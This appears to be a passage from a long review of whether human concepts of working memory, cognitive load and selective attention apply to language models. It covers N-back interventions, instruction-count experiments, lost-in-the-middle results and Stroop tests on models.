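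Even when the models wrongly accepted a lure as a match, they contained the information needed to reject it. The probes correctly classified a median of 95% of these lures at 2-back and 86% at 3-back, but only 53% to 69% in the four GPT-2 models at 3-back.

A probe cannot show that a model uses the information it contains. Here, the models' answers barely distinguished matches from lures, even though the probes show that the information needed to tell them apart was present. This was also true of the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, where the probe recognised 99.8% of the accepted lures at 2-back. The probe result is therefore better evidence than the attention weights that this model's trouble comes after the letters have been located.

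### Concentrating the weights or removing the content

Finally, Gong changed the computation, mostly at N = 2, 3 and 4. Dividing a head's attention scores by a number below 1 before turning them into weights makes the weights more concentrated. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, dividing by 0.67 changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04.

To remove content, Gong first found the directions in which the models' vectors differ from letter to letter. Gong then erased half of the content along those directions, at every layer, for each earlier letter except the target. Every letter kept its place in the sequence, but the distractors became harder to identify.

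| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Ablate the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Ablate ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Concentrate the weights of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Spread out the weights of the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove the same amount in random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |

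Removing the distractors' content raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At 2-back and 3-back, it cut the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. In Qwen2.5 14B, d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's 2-back score with the content left in. Larger models tended to gain more.

A simple formula shows why concentrating the weights of a few heads might achieve so little. Let S be how far apart the real comparison pushes matches and non-matches, and let β be the shift that distractors add. β is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. If distractors add variance $\sigma_D^2$ to the decision and everything else adds $\sigma_z^2$, then

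$$d' = \frac{S + \beta}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

With invented values of S = 3, β = −0.5, $\sigma_D^2$ = 3 and $\sigma_z^2$ = 1, d′ is 1.25. Removing half of all distractor content halves β and divides $\sigma_D^2$ by four, which raises d′ to 2.08. If three heads carry only a tenth of the distractor content, removing all of it from those heads raises d′ only to 1.38. However, the formula is incomplete. It predicts that removing all distractor content should work best, but in Gong's models full removal raised d′ by only 0.46, a smaller gain than removing half produced.

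### How far the comparison settles the dispute

The contrast between 0.60 and 0.05 makes the evidence for interference look stronger than it is, because the two interventions were not equally powerful. Content removal acted on every layer and on every earlier letter except the one the experimenter chose to spare. Concentrating the weights acted on three heads and could only add weight to the letters they already weighted most. When a head put most of its weight on a lure, this would have made the error worse.

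Gong also varied how concentrated the attention weights were in every head at once, at 2-back and 3-back. Concentrating the weights was the best setting in only 2 of 30 cases, while spreading them out was best in 19. This counts against the precision account, but the change also affected heads that do unrelated work. A fairer test would use the same knowledge of the target to move the important heads' weight directly onto it. If that also raised d′ by about 0.60, the precision account would be plausible again.

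A third possible explanation is that the models may use a crude rule, answering "match" to any recent copy of the letter. This would explain why they accepted 79% of the nearby lures even though their vectors contained the correct distance. Content removal would also help a model that used this rule, because it blurs the copies that the model wrongly accepts.

The models missed some true matches, so they did not follow the rule strictly. Their median hit rate was about 88% at 2-back and 77% at 3-back, although Gong reset the threshold for answering "match" at each N, which also affects hits. The rule is therefore at most part of the explanation. In the formula, accepting recent copies corresponds to β, and general confusion among letters corresponds to $\sigma_D^2$. Researchers could separate the two effects by erasing only the distractors that differ from the current letter. Every misleading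 copy would remain, so any improvement would have to come from less confusion among letters.

### Why a second layer removes the limit

The small transformer of the precision account has a handicap that real language models do not share. With one layer and fixed attention weights, its output is a sum in which each letter makes its own contribution, and no such sum can test whether two letters are the same. Suppose the current letter contributes f and the target contributes g. The model needs a high total for the two matches, A with A and B with B, and a low total for the two mismatches, A with B and B with A. But

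$$[f(A) + g(A)] + [f(B) + g(B)] = [f(A) + g(B)] + [f(B) + g(A)]$$

so both matches cannot score higher than both mismatches.

A one-layer model therefore has to make the comparison in its attention weights, by giving the target a different weight when it matches the current letter. Gong trained 300 of these models and then replaced their attention weights with fixed weights on the current letter and the target. Attention was now on exactly the right letters, but the models' d′ was within 0.07 of zero.

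The results also did not support the assumption that the target's lead over its neighbours shrinks as N rises. The part of the lead that comes from position was 4.5 at N = 1, rose to 6.7 at N = 5 and fell to 3.6 at N = 6. Across the 300 models, this part was almost unrelated to d′. Competition between positions did play some role, because the decline flattened when Gong used a formula that weights each position independently. Even so, the precision account failed its most specific test in the kind of model it was designed for.

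With two layers, the problem becomes easy. A head in the first layer can use position alone to copy the letter from N positions back into the vector at the current position. That vector then contains both letters, so the second layer only has to compare them and no longer has to choose among 24 positions. Researchers have found a similar split between layers in other small transformers. In the induction circuit that Barez and colleagues describe, one head copies information about each token to the next position, and a head in a later layer uses it to continue a repeated sequence.

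Gong's two-layer models had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6, with no decline as N increased. A single two-layer model that learned all six tasks did even better. The copying step needs a suitable way of encoding position. Models with no position code, or one that always favours recent letters, scored only 1.3 to 1.8.

The transformer design therefore doesn't make the N-back limit inevitable. The pretrained models had more than enough layers for the two-step solution, but training left them with a worse one, perhaps because comparing a letter with the one exactly four back seldom helps predict ordinary text.

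The design could still contribute indirectly. A two-layer model trained only on N-back can use its vectors just for a few letters and positions, while a general language model uses the same vectors for grammar, facts and much else. Some interference may result from storing so much together. Success on 24 letters also doesn't contradict the proof by Veličković and colleagues, which is about what happens as texts get very long.

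For comparison, Gong trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one item at a time and stores only a fixed-length list of numbers between items. An LSTM that stored 512 numbers solved every N-back task, but when it stored only 32, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N rose. That decline depended on the size of the store, so "capacity limit" describes it much more literally than it describes the decline in Qwen2.5 14B.

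### Whether to call it a working memory limit

These experiments support some claims about working memory in the fifteen models better than others. The load effect is clear. There is also good evidence that the models hold earlier letters in a usable form and use them, because erasing the target's letter destroyed performance while erasing random content did not. Since the models do use the letter N positions back, the mechanism looks more like how they use a limited capacity than a replacement for one.

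The evidence for a human-like mechanism is much weaker. People also make more errors on lures, and *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?* gives the common explanation that constantly updating the items in memory makes it hard to separate relevant from irrelevant ones. Theories of this kind hold that the right item is available but others compete with it when it is used, which fairly describes Gong's results.

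The description is also very general. A radio tuned to one station can pick up another on a nearby frequency, but this doesn't show that the radio has a human-like memory limit. Theories of human memory also include processes that the models lack. Chattaraj and Raj distinguish competition at recall from interference that damages a new memory before it has stabilised. Only competition at recall has a counterpart in these transformers, because the vectors for earlier tokens stay fixed.

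Gong's results also come from a single task. People's scores on it often correlate poorly with their scores on other working memory tests, although *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data* cites studies that found a closer link after combining several tests of each kind. The largest model tested was from 2024 and had 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which did better than people on 1- to 3-back, may have overcome this interference or may show it only at higher N. Outside researchers cannot use the same methods to find out, because the developers have not released the models' weights.

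"Interference between letters at the point of decision" therefore describes Gong's finding better than "limited working memory". The broader term would be more reasonable if the same intervention worked on a different task. For example, researchers could erase the content of the old values in the lists of updated values from *Unable to Forget* and see whether models recover the latest one. The case for it would be stronger still if the overlap between two letters' vectors predicted which letters a model confuses, and if the same measure predicted errors on the other task.

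A small amount of extra training could show that the attribution is wrong. The probes were simple classifiers, so the information needed to reject lures was already in a form that one further step of computation could read. Researchers could train Qwen2.5 14B briefly on 2-back and then test it at 6-back. If the decline disappeared at 6-back too, the original errors would have come from the model not routinely using the information, rather than from an inability to hold or retrieve it.

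## Judging claims that a model is overloaded

A model given forty instructions will often miss some of them, and its users may say it was overloaded. Since 2025, researchers have made this claim more formally, mostly by borrowing from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. Researchers who call a model overloaded in this sense are claiming that it has a limited working memory and that the task exceeded the limit.

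### Load in people

Sweller's theory of teaching holds that people learn less when a lesson overloads them, meaning that it demands more working memory than they have. The demand depends on how many elements they must process together, not on how much material there is. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, give the periodic table as an example. Memorising its symbols is hard work, but the load is low because you can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 involves much less material, but the load is higher because a beginner has to relate 15 symbols across three lines of working.

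Elements are much like Cowan's chunks. "Dog" is three elements to someone just learning to read English and one to a fluent reader, so the same page can overload the learner but not the fluent reader.

Researchers usually measure load by asking people to rate their mental effort on a single scale. According to *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, some use a second task or record heart rate or eye blinks instead, and critics have complained that no adequate measure exists. Most of these methods don't work for a language model, because it has no heart rate or blinks to record and its effort ratings may only imitate a person's, but researchers can still give it a second task.

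Cognitive load theory divides load into three kinds: intrinsic load comes from the material, extraneous load from poor presentation, and germane load from the useful work of learning. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, objects that researchers often decide which kind was present after seeing the results. In one case, students who practised on varied problems reported more load but did better on later tests, so researchers concluded that the extra load was germane. In another, students who drew their own diagrams did worse than students given finished ones, and researchers concluded that drawing had added extraneous load. If the theory can explain both better and worse performance in this way, neither result tests it.

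Better performance from a technique meant to reduce load can also mislead, because the technique may have worked for another reason. *The mental workload of conducting research in assessor cognition* (Gingerich and Yeates, 2019) discusses techniques meant to lighten the load on people who assess medical trainees. The techniques improved the assessments, but neither of two separate measures showed that lower load was the reason.

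### Load theory and groups of agents

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, apply load theory to agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks. They define an agent's working memory as a limited "attention budget" and overload as a demand that exceeds it. Their system, CoThinker, divides a problem among several agents with different styles of thinking. The agents share a running summary, and a moderator limits how many messages each agent reads. Shang and colleagues call the theory a "design lens" and don't claim that models and people share a mechanism.

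As evidence for the analogy, they measured how widely a model spreads its attention weights, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

which is 0 when one token gets all the weight and highest when every token gets the same. Entropy rose from 4.44 to 4.80 and 5.04 as arithmetic problems got harder, although the inputs were of similar length. Shang and colleagues take this as a sign of rising load. But attention weights sum to one on easy problems as well as hard ones, so a wider spread doesn't show that anything is running out. A model with no limit at all should also read more widely when more of the text is relevant.

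Shang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. More complex instructions lowered perplexity from 120.50 to 85.35 on hard tasks and raised it by only about 2%, from 3.37 to 3.45, on easy ones. They attribute the fall to reduced load and the rise to extraneous load. Explaining opposite results in this way is the flexibility that de Jong criticised.

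CoThinker helped most on tasks that required a lot of reasoning. On instruction-following, which Shang and colleagues class as low in load, the overhead of coordination outweighed the benefit. The theory predicts this pattern, but a group of agents also makes several attempts at a problem, and extra attempts could help with reasoning even if no single agent was overloaded.

Other researchers use the theory differently. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025) applies it to how a model uses its tokens. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes the context window as "functionally analogous to working memory without a capacity ceiling", which is nearly the opposite of Shang and colleagues' view. The theory can't settle the disagreement because it was developed to describe people and doesn't specify which part of a model corresponds to working memory.

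### Failure without overload

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, no matter how many steps came before, and any mistake spoils the final answer. Its chance of completing 50 steps is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The model fails nearly two thirds of the time, even though the fiftieth step is no harder than the first. The table gives the chance of finishing for other task lengths and accuracies.

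| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A researcher who saw only the top row could easily conclude that the model hits a limit somewhere between 10 and 200 steps. The success rate falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. It falls to one half after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

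"Overload" adds something to this account only if individual steps get less accurate as the task grows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. By turn 15, Qwen3 32B (2025), the best model in the main test, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors. An average accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce that result.

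But accuracy on individual turns did fall as the conversation went on, so independent errors weren't the whole explanation. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Kimi K2 (2025) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell when the researchers put mistakes into the history instead. The models were copying their own errors, as some did in the N-back task, and the number of turns had done little harm by itself. Mistakes in the history didn't have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering.

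Load theory wouldn't predict overload here, since each turn involves only the old total and one new number. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing for overload, Sinha and colleagues named several words at once and required an immediate answer. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get 80% of the totals right with more than six words. When written reasoning was allowed first, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) handled over 100 words and GPT-5 (2025) handled 2,176. Writing things down also relieves load in people. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to calculate each token, so the models that answered immediately may have run short of computation rather than memory.

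### Counting instructions

Many experiments increase the number of instructions instead of the number of steps. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that the share of answers satisfying every instruction falls steadily, while accuracy on each instruction falls less. For GPT-4o (2024), accuracy per instruction fell from 94% with one instruction to 85% with ten, and only 21% of answers satisfied all ten. If errors were independent, a model with 85% accuracy per instruction would satisfy all ten about 20% of the time ($0.85^{10} \approx 20\%$), so multiplication explains almost all of the gap between 85% and 21%. If accuracy per instruction had stayed at 94%, the model would have satisfied all ten about 54% of the time. Only the drop from 94% to 85% is left for overload to explain.

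Counting only flawless answers hides this difference. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of instructions from 10 to 160, and by 80 instructions almost no answer from any of the five models was flawless. A model that followed each instruction 95% of the time would follow all 80 in less than 2% of its answers.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints on a short text, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter. The average pass rate for a single constraint followed

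$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$$

where k is the number of constraints. At k = 8 this gives 41%, while the models satisfied all eight constraints 5.7% of the time. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, which may seem to refute independence, but averages over unequal models can't be multiplied like this. If one model passed 80% of constraints and another passed 2%, their average would be 41%, and independent errors would still give them an average of about 8% on all eight. Vasileva found that failures within each model were nearly independent.

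The fall from 72% to 41% is the more interesting result, because independent errors with a constant rate would leave that number unchanged. The fall was much larger for constraints that apply to the whole text, such as an exact word count, than for a ban on a single word. We would expect this if models have trouble keeping track of many requirements at once.

But more constraints can also make a text harder to write. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, makes this objection to most such experiments. Asked only to keep lines of code under 80 characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024) complied 97% and 99% of the time. With five more style rules, they complied 2% and 20% of the time. The added rules may have distracted the models or made short lines harder to write. Vasileva excluded contradictory constraints and checked that the individual constraints were no harder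 at high k, but compatible constraints can still make each other harder to meet.

Kutomanov avoids the problem with rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. No rule affects any other, and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini (2024) made 95% of its replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, or with about 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. This is good evidence that adding rules makes each rule less reliable in that model. But because the rules don't interact, the task is low in load by Sweller's definition even when the list is long, like the periodic table. A long list also dilutes the attention weights, which might explain the decline without working memory.

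The shape of a decline may be more informative. In IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov reviews, models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell in a roughly straight line, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025) were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. Exceeding a limit should cause a sudden drop like this, but the drop could also mark the point at which the words no longer fit into a report of the model's usual length.

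### Distractors and second tasks

Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of load and length. Models answered questions that required facts from several documents, with irrelevant passages mixed in. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) was 85% with no irrelevant passages, 82% when the irrelevant share was 20%, and 72% when it was 80%. In a control condition with neutral filler of matching length, its accuracy was 82%.

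According to Adapala's theory, performance drops sharply once relevant and irrelevant tokens together exceed a fixed capacity. The results fit this poorly, since the decline was gradual and accuracy was lower with distractors than with filler, which also consists of irrelevant tokens. Competition from misleading passages is a simpler explanation, and accuracy fell more when the distracting material resembled the task. The advantage of filler is uncertain, though. The 82% score for filler appears to cover all three lengths, so the fair comparison is with the average of the three distractor scores, about 77%.

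Adapala sensibly restricts the conclusion to Gemini. GPT-4o often left out its final answer, and three smaller or older models, including Llama 3 70B (2024), scored 0% even without distractors. Adapala suggests that the questions alone exceeded these three models' capacity, but the zero scores might equally come from a problem with the instructions or the answer format.

Unclear instructions may also have affected the second-task experiments in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026). Mittal took prompts that combined a writing task with a formatting rule and added further questions at the end. When Mittal added five arithmetic problems, compliance with the rule fell from 86–89% to 67–72% in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 (both 2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024). Rules about the end of the response were among the worst affected. Mittal compares this to people forgetting something they meant to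 do later.

A model could, however, read a rule attached to an essay as applying only to the essay. It would then put the required closing phrase at the end of the essay, answer the extra questions below it and fail the check. This reading would barely reduce compliance with rules against using certain words, and compliance with those rules barely fell. When Mittal stated the rule separately and repeated a reminder at the end, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this version also left out the essay, so it removed both the ambiguity and some of the work.

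When a second request lowers a model's score, the drop may also reflect the model's priorities. *TriggerBench* (2026) tested whether models remember to act on something mentioned earlier. An explicit request for something else lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B by more than 70 points on one measure. Developers train models to do what the user has just asked, so the models may have had the capacity for both tasks but favoured the new request.

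The best control comes from *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026), which mixed sums into sentences word by word, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". Some sentences were absurd, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. People under load tend to misread these as the sensible version. Models read the same mixed text and were told either to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence, or to ignore the sums and answer the question.

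Solving the sums generally made no difference for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. These models did worse than on clean sentences even when they could ignore the sums, so the clutter was enough to explain their errors. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread more absurd sentences when they also had to solve the sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% throughout. This is some evidence that the second task impaired those three models, but it isn't conclusive, because solving the sums also meant writing more text before answering the question.

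### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary the length of the input and the number of interacting elements separately. Suppose a model reads a scrambled list of facts, such as that Ann finished a race one place behind Ben and Ben finished one place behind Carl. Every version lists the same number of facts, but one question requires two of them and another requires eight. Half the inputs also contain a page of neutral text. The names and results should be new, since a familiar sequence might count as a single element.

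A model can usually finish one task before it starts the next, so the second task has to be designed to prevent this. For example, the input could include a sum, and the model would have to give the runner's name in capitals if the total is odd and in lower case if it is even. It would have to answer immediately, so it would need both results before writing anything. The researchers could then remove the load by telling the model to ignore the sum and always use capitals, without changing the rest of the text. They would score only whether the name is right.

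| Explanation, acting alone | Add neutral text | Require more facts | Add the sum | Ignore the sum, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Little change | Sharp fall beyond some number | The fall starts at a smaller number | Recovers |
| Longer input | Falls | No change | Falls only as much as extra text would cause | No recovery |
| More distractors | Little change | No change | Falls if the sum resembles the facts | No recovery |
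| Unclear instructions | No change | Falls if the question is confusing | Falls until worked examples clarify the rule | Recovers |
| Independent errors | No change | Falls by multiplication | No change | No change |

The most informative result would be that a second task lowers accuracy more when the model has to combine more facts. If the model uses each fact correctly 98% of the time, independent errors predict a score of 96% with two facts and 85% with eight. Suppose that adding a sum as the second task left the two-fact score at 96% but cut the eight-fact score to 60%, and that the eight-fact score returned to 85% once the model could ignore the sum. Length, distractors and independent errors would not explain this pattern, and worked examples could rule out the possibility that the model misunderstood the task.

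The model could still be short of computation, because the sum and the race both have to pass through the same layers. Letting it write out its reasoning wouldn't settle this, since doing so should help under either explanation. Researchers could instead check inside an open model whether all eight facts are still available when it gives the wrong name. If they are, the model has failed to combine them, and "overload" would be misleading if it suggested that some had been lost.

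## Judging claims that a model has limited attention

When a model overlooks a fact in a long document, people often say that it wasn't paying attention. Taken literally, this means a limit on the model's selective attention caused the mistake.

### One word, two meanings

In psychology, selective attention means giving some information priority over the rest when capacity is limited. Someone at a noisy party uses it to follow one conversation and misses the others.

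A transformer's attention weights sum to one, but that alone doesn't show that its attention is limited. A head uses the weights to average the content of different words, and an average can preserve all the information in them. If one word's content is (4, 0) and another's is (0, 6), equal weights give (2, 3), and a later layer can recover both words by doubling the result. A model also has many heads, each with its own weights.

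A high weight doesn't show that the model uses an item, either. Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their contents are 0, 5 and 9. Its output is

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.4$$

The first word gets 80% of the weight but contributes nothing to the output, while the third gets 10% and contributes almost two thirds of it. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes "attention sinks" in real models, which are tokens at the start of a text that absorb attention weight even when they have little meaning. A head can also put its weight on the right item when the model still answers wrongly, as Gong found on many N-back matches that the model missed.

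Psychologists disagree about whether selective attention is a single process. Suketu Patel, who has given models a well-known attention test, divides human attention into three overlapping systems: alerting, orienting and executive control, which resolves conflicts between responses (interview in Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*).

Even tests of executive control may give inconsistent results. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a colour word, such as RED printed in blue. *The role of inhibitory control in garden-path sentence processing* (2024) found no significant correlation between people's scores on three versions of the task. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* links a considerable part of the variation between people to basic visual processing instead of executive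 control.

Anyone who claims that a model has limited attention should therefore name the component they mean. The claim can have any of the four strengths that apply to claims about working memory: load, function, signature or mechanism.

### Retrieval by cues in reading

The most serious comparison between attention weights and a human process comes from research on reading. According to cue-based retrieval theories, readers can keep only one to three items in focus, so when they reach a verb they have to retrieve its subject from working memory. They retrieve the item that best matches the verb's cues, such as "subject" and "plural".

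This explains why people read "are" faster in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than in "The key to the cabinet are on the table", though both sentences are ungrammatical. "Cabinets" matches the plural cue from "are", so readers sometimes retrieve it instead of "key" and don't notice the error.

In 2021 Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis pointed out that an attention head works in a similar way.

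| Cue-based retrieval in people | Attention head |
|---|---|
| The current word supplies cues. | The current position supplies a "query" vector. |
| Each item in memory has features. | Each readable position has a "key" vector. |
| A closer match makes retrieval more likely. | A closer match gives a higher attention weight. |
| The reader retrieves one item. | The head takes a weighted average of all the items. |

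Earlier researchers found heads in GPT-2 (2019) whose attention weights fitted the human interference pattern. But the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which would mean 144 retrievals per word, while theories of human sentence processing allow one or two. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, therefore built a small network with a single head and trained it on 103 million words of Wikipedia.

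They tested it on sentences from a human experiment, such as "The drawer with the knife really cuts". Drawers don't cut, but people rejected this sentence less often than the same one with "handle" in place of "knife". To model these judgements, Timkey and Linzen compared the attention weights on the two nouns when the network reached the verb:

$$\text{relative attention} = \frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{other noun}}}$$

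A second noun that matched the verb in either meaning or grammatical number lowered this figure. When the noun matched in both, the two effects added up, as they do in people.

Relative attention only partly matched people's judgments. Without a tempting noun, people rejected the bad sentences 75% to 90% of the time, while relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56. Relative attention also fell more for number than for meaning, a difference people didn't show.

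These results show that matching queries to keys can produce human-like interference without anyone programming in grammatical features. They don't show that ordinary language models have limited selective attention, because Timkey and Linzen built the limit into their network. The limit may not be necessary for this interference, since GPT-2 has 144 heads and its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is to the model, still showed the human pattern. Its individual heads were less consistent, with one showing interference only from number and another only from meaning.

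The signature claim about the single-head network has some support, but the mechanism claim has less, because the network averages over many earlier words, whereas in the theories people retrieve a single phrase.

### Facts in the middle of long texts

In 2023 Liu and colleagues reported that language models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used a fact best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input, and much less well when it was in the middle. The effect, known as "lost in the middle", resembles the way people remember the first and last items on a list best.

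Models' difficulty finding facts in long texts has largely disappeared on simple tests. In a common test, researchers hide one fact in a long text and ask the model about it. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Claude 2.1 (2023) found only 27% of such facts in an early test, and cites recall above 99% for Claude 3 Opus (2024). It also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 (2025) found 100%, wherever the fact was in a million tokens. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) was no worse at finding facts in the middle of a document, even when the document nearly filled its context window.

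These tests are easy in one respect, because the text usually contains nothing easily confused with the hidden fact. A model can pass them and still give an outdated value when a list contains hundreds of similar ones. That failure comes from interference between similar items and may have nothing to do with whether the value is in the middle of the text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews evidence that position effects vary with the model, the task and the length of the text. These effects can be marginal in practical document search, since position affects misleading passages as well as useful ones.

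The older U-shaped pattern also has explanations that involve no limit on attention. One is the design of the network. Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that each layer replaces a token's vector with half of its old value plus half of the average of every position it can read, including its own. Nobody has trained this network, and it prefers no position. After two layers, the last token's vector has this make-up:

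| Source | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the last vector | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The last token does well because each layer keeps part of its old vector, and the first does well because every later token also takes in information from it and passes some of it on. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this kind and calls the effect a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers that process text from left to right. It reports that the dip in the middle grew deeper over the first 100 steps of training. But a full training run is far longer, and Gemini's results show that a model can finish training without the dip in its answers, at least on simple questions.

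Training may also explain the U-shape. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that models trained on tasks requiring recall over a long stretch of text recalled early items better, while those trained on tasks weighted towards recent items recalled late ones better. Training on both kinds of task produced the U-shape. The paper attributes the pattern to the demands of the training data rather than to loss of information. It also found that the left-to-right design and attention sinks favour early items, so the two explanations are compatible.

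Older models did show the human signature, but both explanations predict it, so it is weak evidence of a human-like limit. Results from those models do support a load claim, but only for facts in the middle of long texts. Even that claim does not hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions.

### Stroop and flanker tests

People usually name the ink colour of a word more slowly, and a little less accurately, when the word names a different colour. The common explanation is that reading is so practised that people have to suppress it. The task looks like a good test of selective attention because the subject has to prioritise one feature of an object and ignore another.

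*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a text version of the Stroop task to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The models' accuracy fell from 93% when the word and colour matched to 56% when they conflicted, while people's accuracy in earlier data fell from 98% to 93%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word instead of the colour 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

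A model that misunderstood the task and always gave the word instead of its colour would get every matching item right and every conflicting item wrong. A mix of these answers and correct ones would produce the same averages. The text version also replaces the ink with a written colour label, so the model reads both the right answer and the wrong one. The usual explanation of the effect in people, that reading is more practised than naming colours, therefore hardly applies. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised errors by only about 4 percentage points more than in people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

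The flanker task has a similar weakness. Only 18 of Hou and colleagues' models reliably beat chance when all the symbols agreed, and a model can get those items right by reading any of the symbols, not just the middle one. De Langis and colleagues, whose models did poorly when the symbols disagreed, acknowledge that models may have trouble with the idea of the centre.

The Stroop conflict is closer to the human one when models see the words as pictures. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, summarises a 2026 study in which Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed models pictures of word lists and asked for the ink colours. When every word named a different colour from its ink, GPT-4o (2024) got 91% right with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (2024) accuracy held steady up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 (all 2025)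 showed similar declines.

The controls rule out several explanations for the models' errors. Accuracy stayed high on long lists when the words matched their colours, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. That result alone proves little, because the models could have given the same answers by reading the words. But Patel told Dolan that the models were also nearly perfect at naming the colours of strings of Xs, which shows that they could see the colours and keep their place, and that the words themselves caused the errors.

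Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack a mechanism for keeping to a goal when a stronger habit competes with it. A simpler possible explanation is that the models copied their own mistakes, as other models did on the N-back task. A longer list gives a model more chances to read a word by mistake, and the first mistake could make others more likely. The strings of Xs can't test this explanation because they contain no words to read.

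Researchers could test whether the model's own errors caused the decline by writing the first twenty answers themselves, all correct, and asking the model to continue. If it names the remaining colours correctly, its errors caused much of the decline. If it soon goes back to reading the words, the case for weak control becomes much stronger. Both explanations could be partly right, as they were for Gemma 2 27B's drift on the N-back task.

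Patel also says that models tend to solve the task perfectly when they write and run code. He regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. That is reasonable for testing whether the network can suppress a habit, but a claim about what a complete AI system can do would have to count the answers it gets by running code.

### Whether models adapt to conflict

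In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that human-like cognitive control has emerged in models that read both images and text. They tested 47 of these models on Stroop, flanker and related tasks, and found that larger models generally handled conflict better. On the hardest conflicts, however, small models scored at chance and larger ones scored below it. People forced to answer very quickly also score below chance, so Wang and colleagues treat model size as a counterpart to human thinking time.

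A score below chance is good evidence that the misleading feature affected the answers, because guessing would not produce it. But the pattern could arise without human-like control. Small models may fail to interpret the picture and guess, while larger ones can read the misleading word but don't always follow the instruction to ignore it. It is also doubtful that comparing different models is equivalent to comparing one person at different moments.

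A more specific signature is conflict adaptation, in which people handle a conflict better just after handling another one. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave pairs of coloured words to 13 open models. When the second word conflicted with its ink colour, twelve models gave that colour a higher probability if the first word had also conflicted with its ink. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B (2025), was already perfect at the task.

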